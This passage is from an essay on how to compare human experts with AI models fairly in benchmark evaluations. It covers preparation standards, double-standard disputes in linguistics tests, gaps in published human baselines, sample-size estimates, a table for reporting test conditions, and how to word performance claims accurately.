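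Giving experts and models the same opportunity to become informed is a better standard for testing who forecasts well after a fair chance to study a problem. It does not penalise a good biologist for having missed last month's papers, and it resembles how scientists approach an unfamiliar question. Jaffe and Sherburn partly applied this standard by paying their experts to review the literature before starting. However, it is hard to decide what counts as equal preparation. The model has already been trained on much of the literature, so a day of reading may be far too little for the biologists, and critics can always attribute either side's loss to too little preparation.

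*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which includes recommendations for comparing human-led work with AI agents, warns that equal clock time does not mean equal resources. It advises evaluators to account for the number of workers, software licences, computing, tokens and human attention.

A laboratory head deciding whom to ask for a forecast needs a test in which each side works in its own best conditions, with its usual tools, because the result then applies directly to the decision. The expert in *FactoryBench* could use any analysis tools and wrote a small Python toolkit for the test, which helped produce a near-perfect score on the first two levels. Banning the toolkit would have lowered the score and made it a poor measure of how well such an expert can do the job. For the same reason, *Between Spark and Silicon* warns against switching off useful features of the existing workflow to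 make a new system look better.

This standard does not show why one side won. The biologists' 70% might come mostly from the laboratory's records of earlier enzymes, which the model could also have used. The result also depends on how hard the evaluators work to prepare each side. A company might refine its model's scaffold for weeks but give the biologists an afternoon to set up their software. If the biologists normally use an AI model, the test compares a model alone with people assisted by a model.

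Each of the three leads in the table is a correct answer to a different question. A paper makes a mistake when it takes the human score from one standard and the model score from another. For example, comparing biologists who had only the briefing (45%) with the model in its best scaffold (64%) would give the model a 19-point lead, almost twice the largest lead under any single standard.

### The charge of double standards

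In linguistics, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, accuse other researchers of this kind of mixing. They define a double standard as using a task that only one side can take, or scoring the same task differently for each side. They find both in the work of Hu and colleagues, who re-examined the critics' test of whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

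The first complaint is about the paired analysis, which compares models' sentence probabilities with people's judgments of single sentences. No one can measure such probabilities in a person. Leivada and colleagues also extended their search for a cut-off that works without pairing, testing 13 models on two collections of sentences. Even the best cut-offs classified only 55% to 61% of sentences correctly.

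That analysis has its own weakness, because a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to grammar, such as rare words. Comparing two nearly identical sentences removes most of these other influences. Leivada and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that people don't need such pairs, so a model that needs them already differs from people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) is closer to Hu and colleagues' view. It argues that even if every sentence is either grammatical or not, the strength of a model's preference between two versions of a sentence can reveal graded knowledge of the language.

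The second complaint is that Hu and colleagues scored some odd replies from models as correct. Leivada and colleagues report that counting these replies as errors puts people ahead of the two older models. They accept that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the older models, but suggest that this is because the test sentences were already online. So the lenient scoring doesn't seem to explain the newer models' lead over people, though prior exposure to the sentences might.

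Defenders of adapted tests reply that an identical procedure can be unfair. Millière and Rathkopf point to the mirror test, in which researchers put a mark on an animal and watch whether it uses its reflection to remove the mark. An animal might recognise itself but fail the test because it does not care about the mark. Psychologists who compare species therefore look for "species-fair" tests. *Thinking Animals*, a review of a book on animal cognition, also argues that giving several species the same task does not guarantee that they are all taking the same test.

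Millière and Rathkopf also accuse the other side of a double standard. Psychologists accept that people can do well on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, and can do badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers studying models consider almost only the first possibility.

Identical procedures can also make models look better than they are. *Embers of autoregression*, a paper on how training shapes what language models do well, points out that a test made for people is designed to catch the mistakes people tend to make, so it may miss mistakes that only a model would make. The paper recommends first studying a model on its own terms and then comparing the results with human behaviour.

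Adapting a test for models can make the comparison fairer or give the models an unfair advantage. One way to tell which is to give the adapted test to people as well. If people also score much higher when they choose between paired sentences, the pairing made the task easier, and evaluators should compare people and models on the paired version. If only the models improve, the pairing probably removed an obstacle specific to them. This check doesn't work if people already score close to 100% on the original test.

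Leivada and colleagues propose a similar check in the other direction, in which people type their answers, as the models did, instead of pressing a key. They predict that the scores will not change. This check would be cheap to run. No such check is possible for a probability score because people can't produce one, so it should supplement a comparison on a shared task rather than replace it.

### What published baselines leave out

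Readers can judge a choice of standard only if the evaluators describe it. Wei and colleagues drew on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation to produce recommendations for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They turned these into a checklist and used it to review 115 existing baselines. Researchers can also use the checklist to plan or report a baseline.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* draws on their work to recommend that evaluators calculate how many people they need before recruiting, and watch for bias in how they find them. Evaluators should give people enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard. They should report human and model scores using the same statistics, with the uncertainty in both. If they shorten the test for people to save money, they should disclose this, because the shorter version may not be comparable.

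The calculation of how many people to recruit can be simple. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, counting only the variation among experts:

number of experts = (2.8 × standard deviation of experts' abilities / difference to detect)²

If biologists' abilities vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting the model's 10-point lead in the first row of the enzyme test would take at least 8 biologists, and detecting the 2-point lead in the second row would take at least 196. These are minimums because variation among the questions adds uncertainty. An evaluator who can afford only 12 biologists can tell before starting that the test won't be able to confirm a 2-point lead.

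Many publications omit much more basic facts. Of the 49 benchmark reports with a human baseline in the *HumanVQA* audit, 28 did not give the number of people behind it. *HumanVQA* also tested people on the same questions under four viewing conditions. When they saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they scored 66.9%, and 13 of 20 models beat them. When they read the question first and took as long as they wanted, they scored 81.0%, and only 6 models beat them. Readers can't tell what "better than humans" means unless the report states which condition was used.

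The model side of a comparison can be just as poorly documented. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three safety reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard. The reports, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed available, but none fully described how the testers had prompted and equipped the model.

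Reed and colleagues also show how easily scores from different formats end up side by side. They added expert scores from other sources to Gemini's results on six tests, which Google DeepMind had published without human scores. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct statement, while Gemini had to pick only one option. Reed and colleagues disclose this in a caption, but a reader who looks only at the bars would miss it.

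Scores on this test depend heavily on the question format. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one option and 44% when it had to find every correct statement, although the questions also differed slightly between the two versions. Expert virologists scored 22% in the harder format. o3 leads them by 22 points if both scores come from that format, but by 37 points if o3's score comes from the easier one.

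### When a full baseline costs too much

Meeting all these requirements is expensive, and a small team that must recruit enough specialists, pay them well and document everything may decide to go without a human baseline. *STREAM* accepts high cost, legal limits and safety risks as reasons for having no baseline, and gives most credit to developers who estimate what one would have cost. It asks developers without a baseline for another point of comparison, such as a stronger model or score thresholds set by a panel of experts. It also warns that comparing models only with other models can hide a gradual rise to a dangerous level of ability.

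*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, omits a human pass rate for a different reason. The rate would depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work, none of which has a standard setting. Instead, the benchmark rates the expertise each task requires and estimates how long a person would need. This is a sensible way to describe difficulty, but an estimate of how long a task takes does not show how often people get it right. The lack of a standard setting is therefore a better reason to report the setting chosen than to test nobody.

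The resources a baseline needs also depend on its purpose. One expert who solves a question is enough to show that it has an answer. *HumanVQA* notes that the published human scores it could not reproduce had only been meant to show that the tasks were solvable. A claim that a model is better than experts in general needs many more people and much better records. Problems start when someone uses a baseline built for the first purpose to support the second kind of claim. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of a study that claimed its program had exceeded human performance at classifying images, although the human score came from one person.

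### A table for reporting context

Describing the conditions takes little work compared with running a baseline. *STREAM* already asks for most of the relevant facts, but it lists the model's conditions and the people's conditions under separate headings. It asks developers to disclose important differences, but not to estimate whether those differences favour the model or the people. The table below shows both sets of conditions side by side and adds that estimate. The row for time and attempts is filled in for *ABC-Bench*, and the other rows list what evaluators should record.

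| Component | People | Models | Known difference | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Wording, solved examples, practice and feedback | Full prompt, solved examples, and how many prompts the testers tried | | |
| Background material | What they received, in what format, and what they already knew of it | What the prompt contained and in what format | | |
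| Tools and search | Software, websites, colleagues, and the rules on AI | Scaffold, tools, and any limits on search | | |
| Time and attempts | At most five hours per task, of which they used about 4.9 on average; $200 per finished task; 9 to 13 results per task, averaged | Ten runs per task, averaged | The deadline probably cut some of the biologists' work short | Favours the models, by an unknown amount |
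| Prior familiarity | Field, experience, and whether they knew the source paper | Training cutoff, and any checks for leaked questions | | |

The ten runs do not count as a bias in this row, because the models' score is the average of all ten. If ABC-Bench had reported the best run instead, that would have been a second difference in the models' favour.

Evaluators should write "unknown" where they lack a fact, since readers could take an empty cell to mean there was no difference. They should also state whether they measured the direction of a bias or only expect it. In the enzyme test, an evaluator might reasonably expect stability-prediction software to help biologists more than it helps a model, but that expectation could be wrong.

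The last column affects how strong a claim the scores can support. If every known difference favours the losing side, the winner's lead is probably an underestimate. Jaffe and Sherburn reason this way about the version of TasteVal in which only the experts could see their scores, and treat the model's result as a lower bound. If a difference favours the winner, researchers have to state it with the claim. They can't assume that differences favouring opposite sides cancel out unless someone has measured them, because one may be worth 2 points and the other 20.

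### Wording a claim when some rows differ

Suppose the laboratory with the enzyme can afford to collect only two of the six scores in the invented test. It gives 12 biologists the briefing and runs the model in its best scaffold. A press officer might then write, "The model is better than biologists at predicting the results of protein experiments."

Almost every part of that sentence is too broad. The test covered one kind of change to one enzyme, but the sentence makes a claim about protein experiments in general. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes this as common in AI research, where people report a benchmark score as if it were the general ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The sentence also generalizes from 12 people to biologists as a group. Most seriously, it omits that only the model had the software.

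A more accurate version would be: "On 100 questions about single changes to one enzyme, the model predicted 64% of the results correctly using stability-prediction software. Twelve biologists averaged 45% with only a written briefing. The software may explain part of the difference, because no biologist could use it."

A paper should also give the uncertainty in both scores and include the completed table. It still has to state the mismatch in tools in the same passage as the scores, since many readers won't reach the table. Srivastava and colleagues take similar care with their two human attempts per task, calling each a "comparison point" and not a model solution.

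The laboratory could improve the claim further by running the model with only the briefing, which requires no more biologists. In the invented test, the model then scores 55% and keeps 10 points of its 19-point lead. The paper could then claim that the model did better than these biologists when both had only the briefing. It still could not claim that the model would do better in the biologists' own laboratory, where they lead by 6 points in the invented scores.

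Charts and headlines have less room, but a few words are often enough to state the main difference. *HumanVQA* recommends labelling a human score "display-limited" if people could not zoom in on the images. The press officer could write, "Model with prediction software beats 12 biologists without it."
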